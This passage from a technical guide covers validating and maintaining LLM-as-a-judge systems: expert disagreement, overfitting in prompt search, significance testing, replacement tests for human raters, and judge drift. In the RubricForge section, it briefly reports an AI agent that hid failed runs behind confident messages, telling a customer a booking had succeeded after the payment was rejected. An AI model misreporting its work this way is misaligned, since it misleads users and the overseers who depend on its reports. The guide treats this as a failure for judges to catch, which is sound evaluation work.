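Paying for more experts adds labels, but the experts may disagree, and only some disagreements call for a change to the rubric. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing a choice on raters who find both verdicts reasonable.

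| Cause of the disagreement | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric lacks a rule | Each expert applies a different rule consistently | Choose a rule and add it |
| The item lacks information | The experts fill the gap with different assumptions | Supply the information or drop the item |
| One expert made a mistake | That expert changes the label when shown the evidence | Correct the label |
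| The experts weigh the same facts differently | They still disagree after discussing the rule | Keep both labels and accept the limit |

A study of the Thai bar exam shows how experts can disagree when a rubric is missing a rule. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners grade the same 15 essay answers out of 10. The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions (an alpha of 0.75). On the third, some answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the official rubric did not cover. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points and the other two gave 6 to 8, so alpha fell to −0.34.

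Averaging these scores would give about 5, which none of the examiners considered right. One more sentence in the rubric would resolve the disagreement, but someone with authority over the exam has to decide what it says. Models can't be relied on to reveal that this decision is needed, since 22 of 26 AI judges scored in or near the majority's range and none reproduced the stricter reading. Nobody would have noticed the gap in the rubric without the stricter examiner, but the judges would have looked badly wrong if that examiner had been the only expert.

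Missing information seems to matter more in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 judgments by physicians on whether chatbot replies met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without any such uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding the missing context should therefore help, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation remains unexplained. Some may be chance, which can't be separated out because no physician judged the same case twice.

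A small pilot can remove avoidable disagreements before the main labelling starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 items to find gaps in its guidelines, revised them, and then had five people label each item. *Thomson* (2026) recommends filling the pilot with varied and difficult cases, and sending any deadlock to a neutral expert so the more persistent person does not win by default.

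It is harder to prove that the remaining disagreement is genuine. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* argues that it must be, because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. But that figure doesn't rule out unclear rules, because a rule with two readings would split annotators into two groups, as it did in the Thai exam, and would rarely produce five different answers. Comparing the annotators' written reasons would be a better test.

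Genuine disagreement between experts limits how well any judge can score. Two physicians labeled most HealthBench cases, and when they disagreed, a judge could match only one of them. Even a judge that matched every unanimous case would therefore agree with individual physicians at most about 89% of the time (all of the 77.5% that were unanimous plus half of the 22.5% that were split). In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589 and the best judges agreed with them at about 0.60, so more prompt editing could gain little.

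Builders can avoid the limit by leaving out disputed items, as *Through the Judge's Eyes* did when raters' scores varied widely, but the result describes only the easier cases. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that its judge did better on items where more of its five annotators agreed, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. Usually, raters must choose one verdict, and the combined result is treated as the truth. In a test on toxic comments, the judge selected that way performed 34% worse than the one selected by Guerdan and colleagues' approach.

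The choice of raters can matter more than the wording of the rubric. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Random error does not explain the gap, because the crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Before collecting labels, builders therefore have to decide whose standard the judge should follow, and they have to name that group whenever they report agreement.

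## Does the improvement hold on new cases?

Often only part of the improvement holds on new cases. In one of Acharya and colleagues' tests, almost none of the gain from a prompt search carried over to new items. A refined prompt can look better than it is because its rules fit individual items, because the builder tried many prompts and kept one that scored best by chance, or because the test set had too few failures to tell two prompts apart. An edit can also fix the cases it was written for but cause errors on others.

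### Rules written for single items

Suppose the invented airline judge passes a reply that leaves out the fee for a surfboard. The builder adds "Fail replies about surfboards that do not state the fee", which corrects the verdict on that item. If three of 30 tuning items are each corrected by a rule like this, agreement across the 30 rises by 10 percentage points, but the judge is no better at spotting a missing fee for a cello. The builder can look for such rules by removing one rule at a time and running the judge on new items. If no verdict changes, the rule probably did little beyond correcting the item that prompted it.

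Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested on new runs whether each criterion in a tuned rubric helps. Their method, RubricForge, uses GEPA to tune a rubric for deciding whether an AI agent has completed a task. The tuned rubric for customer-service tasks has five criteria. On 62 new runs, removing any one of three criteria (the agent logged the user in, verified the order, communicated clearly) changed none of the reported results. Removing the criterion about tool errors gave one more correct verdict, and removing the one about fulfilling the request gave one fewer. The test gives no sign that the other four criteria help, though they may matter on other runs, and when two criteria overlap, removing only one can leave the results unchanged even if the pair is useful.

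### Choosing the best of many prompts

Luck inflates the winning prompt's score more when more prompts are compared on fewer items. The table shows the winner's average score if every prompt would agree with the labels 80% of the time in the long run and the prompts err independently.

| Prompts compared | 50 validation items | 200 validation items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 88% | 84% |
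| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Suppose ten prompts all have a true score of 80%. With 50 items, the standard error of each measured score is 5.7 points, and the best of the ten is on average about one and a half standard errors too high, at about 89%. On new items, that prompt's score falls back to 80% on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because prompts derived from one another share many errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, it is half as large.

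RubricForge's search scored six rubrics on 26 validation runs. The starting rubric produced 17 correct verdicts, and the five new ones produced 19, 19, 18, 20 and 18. Six equally good rubrics averaging 18.5, as these do, would have a best score of about 21 if their errors were independent, or about 20 if their errors had a correlation of 0.75. The scores therefore give no reason to think that any of the six is better than the rest, although Quinn and colleagues treat the rise from 17 to 20 as evidence that the tuning works. The winner's lead over the starting rubric shrank from 11.5 percentage points on the validation runs to 4.8 on the test runs.

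### A difference of three runs

Those 4.8 points amount to three runs on τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and a program checks the final state of the database to see whether the agent succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, was both the agent and the judge.

| | Starting rubric | Tuned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the judge passed (of 52) | 9 | 6 |
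| Successful runs that the judge failed (of 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts (of 62) | 45 | 48 |

The share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 0.173 to 0.115. That is a third fewer false passes, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, and the tuned rubric was right on all three.

McNemar's test, the usual way to compare two judges on the same items, uses only the items where one judge is right and the other is wrong. If the rubrics are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all three favour the tuned rubric is (1/2)³ = 1/8, and the chance that all three favour the starting rubric is the same, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25.

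The paper reports 0.248 and calls the test exact. That number actually matches a common approximation, the chi-square test with a continuity correction:

(|3 − 0| − 1)² / (3 + 0) = 4/3

A chi-square value of 4/3 with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.248. The two results hardly differ here, but the approximation is generally unreliable with so few disagreements.

Three disagreements could not have produced a significant result, since the lowest p-value they allow is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six, all in the same direction (2/64 = 0.03). A test set twice as large would have been enough if the pattern had continued. Quinn and colleagues argue that their test had enough power because it separated the tuned rubric from two much worse judges, but a test that detects large differences can still miss small ones.

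The study does support the more modest claim that the tuned rubric did no worse than the starting one on any of the 62 runs and caught some failures that the agent had covered up with a confident message. In one, the booking tool rejected the payment but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through. (The paper lists failed authentication as the criterion for this catch, but that was not the problem.) The study does not establish that tuning lowers the rate of false passes. On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, false passes went from 23 to 22 of 47. The tuned judge's graded scores there were also further from the true ones, by a statistically significant 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1.

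Quinn and colleagues also argue that false passes matter more than overall agreement, because a false pass can release a broken agent while a false fail only leads to a retry. Their data show why overall agreement can mislead. A judge that failed every run would be useless, but it would agree with the labels 84% of the time, more often than either rubric. It would also have a false-pass rate of zero, so the false-pass rate is not enough on its own either. False fails can also lead to many retries. With the tuned rubric, the judge rejected eight of the ten successful runs, so an agent that did everything right would need about five attempts to get one accepted. Of the eight runs that the judge passed, only two had succeeded. Reporting fail recall and pass recall together would have made these problems clear.

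### How large a gain can a test detect?

Many prompt edits probably bring gains too small for a typical test set to detect. In *RLPE* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts for benchmark tasks after seeing the results. All but one of the gains were 3 points or less. The exception was a small model that improved its weak prompts for a planning test by about 9 points. These were task prompts, and adding an important missing rule to a judge prompt may bring a larger gain. Still, if an edit changes 10% of a judge's verdicts for a net gain of 3 points, a builder would need about 870 labelled items for an 80% chance of finding that gain significant.

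Judges also react to prompt changes that should make no difference. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos or line breaks to judge prompts, or replaced words with synonyms. They estimated how similar in quality texts with the same score were, and how much this varied between versions of the prompt. For replies in conversations, only 3 of 35 combinations of judge and criterion stayed within the 10% variation they accept. For news summaries, GPT-4o stayed within this limit on three of four criteria but reached 29% on the fourth, coherence.

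A builder can measure this noise by rewording the old prompt without changing its meaning and counting how many verdicts change. If an edit that does change the meaning raises agreement no more than a few such rewordings do, the gain is not evidence that the edit's content matters.

### Edits that break other cases

The tuned rubric in RubricForge didn't turn any correct verdict on τ-bench into a wrong one, but builders can't count on that. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (earlier titled *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*), tested the effect of adding sensible-looking advice to a working prompt. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each did three kinds of task, with 30 cases of each: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions with citations from a supplied text, and following instructions about form. Simple programs checked every answer. Commey compared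 a basic prompt with four extended versions. One version added only a short reminder to follow instructions and made almost no difference. The table shows how many cases Qwen passed with the other prompts.

| Prompt | Extraction | Citations | Instructions | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full set of improved instructions | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
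| Guidance written to avoid conflicts | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The generic rules fixed a net 18 extraction cases but lost 17 citation cases, so the total barely changed. The full set of instructions clearly improved the total, which hides a loss of ten citation cases. Even the guidance written to avoid conflicts with the task lost five citation cases.

The effect also depends on the model. The generic rules that ruined Qwen's citations raised Llama's from 19 to 22 cases.

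The largest drop, from 26 to 9, is too big to be chance, as the 95% intervals (70–95% and 17–48%) don't overlap. Some smaller changes, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16 under the full instructions, may well be noise. The basic prompt was deliberately minimal, which explains most of the gains in extraction. Commey also wrote all the prompts, cases and checks.

Commey studied general advice in task prompts. An edit to a judge prompt that targets one known error should have narrower effects, but broad instructions to judges can do similar damage, as Peng and colleagues' instruction to be stricter did to some of their models. As in software engineering, the remedy is to keep the old cases and rerun them after every change. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases. A builder should count the verdicts an edit fixed separately from those it broke, because the two can cancel out in the net figure.

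### Wording that assumes the fault

An edit that tells the judge a fault is common, such as "These replies usually leave out the fee", is especially likely to look good on the failures that led to it. The judge expects the fault, so it gets those verdicts right without reading more carefully. The errors this causes appear on good replies, where the judge reports a fault that isn't there.

Brown and colleagues compared such wording with a request to check, and their experiment also shows how large the difference is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs by AI agents and mark which of seven or nine kinds of error each run contained. They then added a sentence to its prompt that named all the kinds of error, and measured what share of the unmarked kinds it now marked. For example, if it had marked two of seven kinds at first and five after the change, that share would be three of the remaining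 five, or 60%.

| What the added sentence did | Remaining kinds of error now marked |
|---|---|
| Stated that the run contained the errors | 65% |
| Told the judge to treat the run as containing them | 46% |
| Told the judge to check for them | 24% |
| Said that a reviewer had flagged them and they should be verified | 22% |

Confident wording had a similar effect. In a separate comparison, the judge added 62% of the remaining kinds of error when a note said the run was "definitely" showing an error, and 22% when it said "possibly". The note's supposed source also mattered. The judge added 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert and 38% when it was attributed to another AI judge.

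The test had no reference answers for the kinds of error, so some of the extra marks may have been correct. It also used only one judge model. The sentences described a particular run, whereas a rubric applies to every item, so a general claim about "these replies" might have a weaker effect. But in another test, which had correct answers and used four judges, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did on four of five datasets. On web-research tasks, claims of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts and claims of success overturned 14%. Assertive wording therefore seems most likely to make a judge too harsh.

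An edit should tell the judge what to look for and what verdict to give for each finding, without suggesting which finding is likely. For the airline judge, that could be "Find the fee in the policy. Fail the reply if it does not state that fee. Pass it if it does, or if no fee applies." Observations about how often a fault occurs belong in the builder's notes. The builder should also test the edit on good replies that resemble the failures, such as replies that do state a fee.

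### May the judge replace human raters?

A judge that has improved may still be worse than a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge can stand in for human raters. It asks whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the judge gives its verdicts on them.
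2. Set one rater aside. On each item, compare how well the judge and that rater match the remaining raters.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because the judge is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
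5. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's reduced share.
6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and one rater tie on 80 of 100 items, the judge does better on 8 and the rater on 12. Ties count for both, so their shares are 0.88 and 0.92. The allowance for experts lowers the rater's share to 0.72, and the judge wins (p < 0.001 before the correction). The smaller allowance for crowdworkers lowers it only to 0.82, and the judge does not win (p = 0.09). A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the builder has to choose and justify the allowance before seeing the results.

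Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With plain prompts, no model passed the test on two of them, MT-Bench and a set of news summaries. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass on the summaries, while asking for reasoning before the verdict often made results worse. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority of experts on 68% of items, and pairs of experts agreed on 66%, yet it did not win against any expert. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, so the test may have lacked statistical power, and failing it does not prove that a judge is worse than people.

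Skewed labels can have the opposite effect and let a poor judge pass the test. Raters gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores, so it passed on that criterion, even though its scores for the summaries overall had a correlation of only 0.12 with the raters'. The same problem affects the many judges used where failures are rare. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rare labels more weight. For a team that relies on one expert, as Honeycomb did, they suggest recruiting less qualified raters and testing whether the judge or these raters match the expert better. Weak raters make either version of the test too easy to pass, so the builder should report how well the raters agree with one another.

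The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, does not. It draws random samples of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict, and compares agreement in this mixed panel with agreement in the all-human panel. By default, disagreement may be up to a tenth higher in the mixed panel, so if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays above the limit in at least 95% of the samples.

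About 100 items were often enough for the test. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, including some simple labelling tasks, models that reasoned before answering passed in 71 of 201 combinations. One dataset had independently known correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if the human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree.

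Better prompting rarely turned a fail into a pass. The open models passed in 18.8% of cases with GEPA's prompts and 19.8% with the ordinary reasoning prompt. Counting each model's best prompting method raises the number of passes from 71 to 95. But the researchers chose the best method using the same items that decided the pass, so some of the 24 extra passes may be luck, as the winning score in a prompt search can be.

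### A protocol for the final test

1. Lock the held-out set before the first edit, and make sure it includes enough failures. If two prompts disagree on about 6% of failures, as in RubricForge, even 100 failures will yield only about six disagreements. Decide in advance which measure counts.
2. Freeze the new prompt. Run it, the old prompt and a harmless rewording of the old prompt on the same held-out items, several times each.
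3. Report fail recall and pass recall with 95% intervals, and the numbers of verdicts fixed and broken. Twelve fixed and four broken gives p = 0.08, which is promising but not conclusive.
4. Rerun all the old labelled cases, including good items and errors fixed in earlier rounds. Read every verdict that has become wrong, and reject the edit if it lets through a failure that the builder cannot accept.
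5. Run the old and new prompts on a second judge model. If only the first model improves, the edit probably corrects that model's habits and may have to be redone when the model changes.
6. If the result is disappointing and the prompt needs more work, collect new items for the next final test. The old held-out set has now influenced the prompt and can serve only for validation.

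## How is a judge kept accurate once it is in use?

A judge that does well in its final test can become less accurate later. Judge drift is a loss of agreement with the intended standard caused by a change in the items the judge receives, while its model and prompt stay the same. For example, if the invented airline opened a route to a ski resort, its chatbot would answer questions about skis, which no labelled item covers. Agreement can also fall if the standard changes, as when the airline's lawyers add a rule about compensation, or if the provider replaces the model that runs the judge.

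| What changed | Effect on old labelled items | Effect on new items | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items | None | The judge matches fresh labels less often | Label some of the new items and refine the prompt |
| The standard | Experts would now label some of them differently | The judge still applies the old rule | Change the rubric and correct the old labels |
| The judge model | Verdicts change although items and prompt do not | Verdicts change in ways the old items may only partly reveal | Test the new model before relying on it |

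Builders need both a fixed set of labelled items and fresh labels on recent ones. A fixed set cannot reveal judge drift because its items never change. If the judge's accuracy changes on recent items, fresh labels alone cannot show whether a new kind of item or a new model caused it.

### PromptOps and a sudden shift

Kleinkop and colleagues treat refinement as continuing maintenance. Their framework, PromptOps, stores every item, verdict and piece of feedback, and divides the work into four decisions:

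1. **When to refine.** The system revises the prompt on a schedule, or whenever the recent average error reaches a limit.
2. **With which method.** There are five: GEPA; SIMBA, which adds rules or examples drawn from past runs; Rubric Synthesis, which changes only the rubric; and two ways of searching for a good set of examples. The system can also run several in sequence.
3. **On which records.** By default, the records since the last revision serve for rewriting, and the batch before them for comparing candidates.
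4. **How to update the prompt.** In Rubric Synthesis, a stronger model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The best of these twelve and the unchanged rubric goes into use.

They tested the framework on streams of 500 turns from conversations with an online store's chatbot. Each turn had an average human score from 1 to 5, and a judge's error is the average distance between its scores and the human ones. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of the open model Gemma 4, and GPT-5.4 rewrote their prompts. On the standard schedule, it did so after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

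To imitate drift, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214. They built three types of stream, called Low–First, Split and Easy. The table compares the error of medium-sized Rubric Synthesis with the GPT judge to that of the unchanged first prompt.

| Items | Low–First | Split | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 58.0% lower | 55.2% lower | 1.3% lower |
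| 215–265, just after it | 12.1% higher | 77.7% higher | 27.4% lower |
| 266–417, after one more revision | 10.8% lower | 106.4% higher | 24.4% lower |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 24.9% lower | 35.8% lower | 30.7% lower |

On the Low–First streams, the refined judge at first had less than half the error of the unrefined judge, then slightly more, and finally less again, but by a smaller margin. On the Split streams, the refined judge's error was more than twice the unrefined judge's for about 150 items.

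The choice of records probably slowed the recovery. At item 265, the rewriter worked from items 164 to 265, half of which came from before the shift, and the system compared the candidates on items 96 to 163, all from before the shift. The judge's error on the Low–First streams was 0.66 before that revision and 0.69 after it, and fell to 0.52 only after the next revision. Part of the swing also occurred because the new items happened to suit the untouched prompt better. The reported figures imply that its error dropped from about 0.9 to 0.6 at the shift.

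The shift changed how common each score was but introduced no new subjects. Refinement on the early items may simply have fitted the prompt to how often each score appeared in them, the "prevalence hacking" that Melcer and colleagues found in task prompts. Kleinkop and colleagues think the refined prompts had become specialised, but their experiments do not establish the cause.

Across the nine runs with a shift, no method was best for both judges. GEPA followed by an example search had the lowest median error with the GPT judge, and medium-sized SIMBA had the lowest with Gemma. The researchers had first tried 23 set-ups on streams without a shift. Only two, small and medium Rubric Synthesis, offered a good trade-off for both judges, meaning that no alternative was both cheaper and more accurate.

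The timing of revisions also mattered. In another test on the Low–First streams, the system revised the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 items reached 0.4. This lowered the overall error from 0.53 on the fixed schedule to 0.47 for Rubric Synthesis, and from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA. With a window of 50 items and a limit of 0.6, Rubric Synthesis did worse than on the fixed schedule, with an error of 0.56. The 20-item setting also triggered the most revisions, so some of its advantage may come from revising more often rather than at better times.

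These results all come from one dataset, with three repetitions of each condition. The system also received an accurate human score immediately after every item. If labels arrive a week late or cover one item in a thousand, a window of 20 labels may span months of use.

### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix has to work with sparse labels, because its system writes hundreds of thousands of messages a week. Kong and colleagues describe how people check about 300 of them. The sample always contains the same proportions of messages that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected for good, and it favours newer titles, where drift is most likely. At least three raters label each message, and the majority label counts as correct. The company then measures the judge and each rater against that label, and raises an alert if, on any measure:

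judge's result < raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation

The table works this out for fail recall with invented results for three raters.

| Week | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean | Standard deviation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Difficult messages | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Raters happen to agree | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

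Unlike a fixed threshold, the limit falls when the messages are hard for people too. But a standard deviation based on three people is unreliable. A judge with a steady fail recall of 0.82 would trigger an alert only in the third week. In the difficult week, a judge could miss nearly 40% of the bad messages without triggering an alert. The raters also have a small advantage, because their votes, unlike the judge's, help decide the majority label. Using more raters, or pooling the standard deviation over several weeks, would make the rule steadier.

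Netflix applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles. An alert starts another round of rubric tuning on the enlarged set of labels. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it has to revert. During the five-week experiment, the judge stayed within the limit on every measure, so the automatic retuning has never run in live use.

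The weekly reading was still useful, because reviewers found problems that the scores missed. Some borderline messages should pass or fail depending on how confidently they were phrased. Some messages compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion and still read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix changes the guidelines that both its raters and its judges follow. Measuring agreement can't show that the guidelines need to change, because the raters and the judge may be applying the same inadequate rule.

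### Recalibrating a judge at Meta

A real case of drift occurred at Meta, where the AI agent that a judge evaluated had changed. Shahidi and colleagues had tuned the first version of the judge on code changes from the agent's earlier workflow. They made a second version by running AutoRefine, their loop for learning from recorded outcomes, on 125 newer code changes. They then compared the two versions on code changes that neither had learned from.

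| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 17 current changes: Scott's pi | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 17 current changes: correct verdicts | 10 | 13 |
| 16 older changes: Scott's pi | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| 16 older changes: correct verdicts | 12 | 8 |

The new prompt is better on current work but no better than chance on older work. The numbers are small, with three verdicts gained on the current set and four lost on the older one, and the 95% interval for the gain in pi runs from 0.00 to 0.74. The difference between the sets is still plausible, because three workflows produced 12 of the 16 older changes but only 3 of the 17 current ones.

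Most of the gain came from passing more good changes. On a larger set of 43 changes, including some used to choose the prompt, the new version passed 18 of the 20 that developers merged, up from 12. It caught 12 of the 23 that they abandoned, up from 11. This suited Meta, whose target was to pass 90% of good changes, but a team that mainly wants to stop bad code would have gained little.

The result also complicates the advice to rerun all old cases after an edit and reject edits that make the judge get them wrong. Applied strictly, that rule would have kept a judge fitted to a workflow that hardly exists now. Builders should label each old case with its period and source, and retire cases that can no longer occur. If items from both the old and new workflows still arrive, builders can keep a prompt for each and choose between them by source.

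### When the provider replaces the model

A judge can also change because the provider shuts down the model it runs on. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined how public software projects responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut models down. Notice periods ranged from two weeks to a year, and an estimated 82% of the switches to another model came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. The study covers applications of every kind, but judges depend on the same services. OpenAI scheduled a shutdown on 23 October 2026 for GPT-4, the judge that Zheng and colleagues made famous for its agreement with people.

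*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether a newer model judges at least as well as an older one, using successive releases of the MiniMax model on four datasets. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether 600 answers matched a reference answer. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that came from passing a wrong answer varied by up to 56 percentage points between models. An average judge made only about 21 errors, so the gap may amount to a dozen answers, though it would matter more on a harder task.

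Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked most closely at the effects of replacing a judge model with a newer version. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt, and distinguished three kinds of change.

| What happens to the scores | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They all move up or down, and the order mostly stays | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scores or the pass mark |
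| The order of the items changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the old items, or keep the old model |
| They stop distinguishing between items | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new model with this prompt |

If a team had used these judges to select the best 30% of proposals, switching versions would have changed between 37% and 59% of its selection. Running the same version twice would also have changed some of the selection, but switching versions would have changed 12 to 35 percentage points more.

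Reading explanations would not have exposed the Mistral failure. The new version still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when it only had to list defects, its lists separated good proposals from flawed ones better than the old version's did. It failed when turning its assessment into a number. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores but made no difference to the old version.

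Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new model with about 200 calls on labelled items before it goes into use. They first check whether more than half the scores are identical or whether good and bad items score almost the same. They then check whether the ranking of items has changed more than it does between two runs of the same model, and finally whether more than 10% of items cross the pass mark. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but then applied them unchanged to a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test correctly showed that the scores needed adjusting but understated by how much. Of the 48 test items, 12.5% crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of the full collection. Adjusting the scores reduced the figure for the full collection to 19%.

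### Does a refined prompt carry over to another model?

The evidence is mixed, and most of the favourable results are for rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) built a set of criteria with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then gave the same criteria, unchanged, to four other models. On a test of human preferences, the five judges averaged 80.6% accuracy with the criteria and 57.4% without them. *GrowLoop* (2026) gave one refined rubric to two judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts on 86.0% of responses and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83.6%, but both figures may be too high because the judges were tested on the items used to develop the rubric.

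The effects of examples and other prompt choices seem to depend more on the model. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), adding five labelled examples per criterion raised agreement for three of four judges by 5 to 12 percentage points, but the test had only 44 cases. *HPSS* (2025) searched over features of a judge's prompt, such as its scoring scale and the order of its parts, and found that each feature's value varied considerably between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

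*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service company that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions, rather than in a judge. The existing prompt worked well on several new models, and neither manual changes nor two automatic optimisers produced a version that was clearly better on both test sets.

This is likely because a prompt contains two kinds of text. Some sentences describe the standard, such as what counts as a missing fee, and any capable model can use them. Others correct one model's habits. For example, "start high" corrects a model that scores too low, but it may make a lenient model worse. When the model changes, builders should keep the sentences that describe the standard and test each correction by removing it. They should also compare several models on the unchanged prompt before starting a new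 search.

### Has the product become worse, or has the judge changed?

Suppose the airline judge suddenly fails more replies. The chatbot may have become worse, or the provider may have updated the judge model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes using anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled items that the current judge repeatedly rescores. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed.

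Checking a judge continuously is difficult because repeated tests raise false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run 20 times on independent data, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). When Li ran a common version of such a test after every new observation, it raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the gap has moved:

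new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (usual gap − current gap))

Each account's wealth starts at 1. If the judge has not changed, no bet has an expected gain, and the probability that an account ever reaches 100 and raises a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how often someone checks it. Five criteria with a bet in each direction make ten accounts, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. A second set of accounts tracks the chatbot's scores. If both sets raise an alarm at about the same time, the system attributes the alarms to the judge, because a changed judge makes the chatbot's scores untrustworthy.

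In simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which changed the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. When a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the answers had also become worse, but the method is designed to report "judge" in that case too. After a "judge" result, a team therefore has to repair the judge and then check the product again.

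### Comparing scores over time

After any change to the judge, even one that makes it more accurate, its new scores can't be compared directly with its old ones. Suppose the airline judge fails 20% of replies in January. The builders refine its prompt in February, and in March it fails 27%. To find out whether the new prompt caused the increase, they run the new judge on January's replies, and it fails 26% of them.

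reported change = change in the replies + change in the judge

27 − 20 = (27 − 26) + (26 − 20) = 1 + 6 percentage points

Six of the seven points come from the new prompt. The remaining point is well within the margin of error, which is about 5 points with 500 replies from each month, so there is no evidence that the chatbot became worse. A chart that joined the 20% to the 27% would have made the chatbot appear to get much worse.

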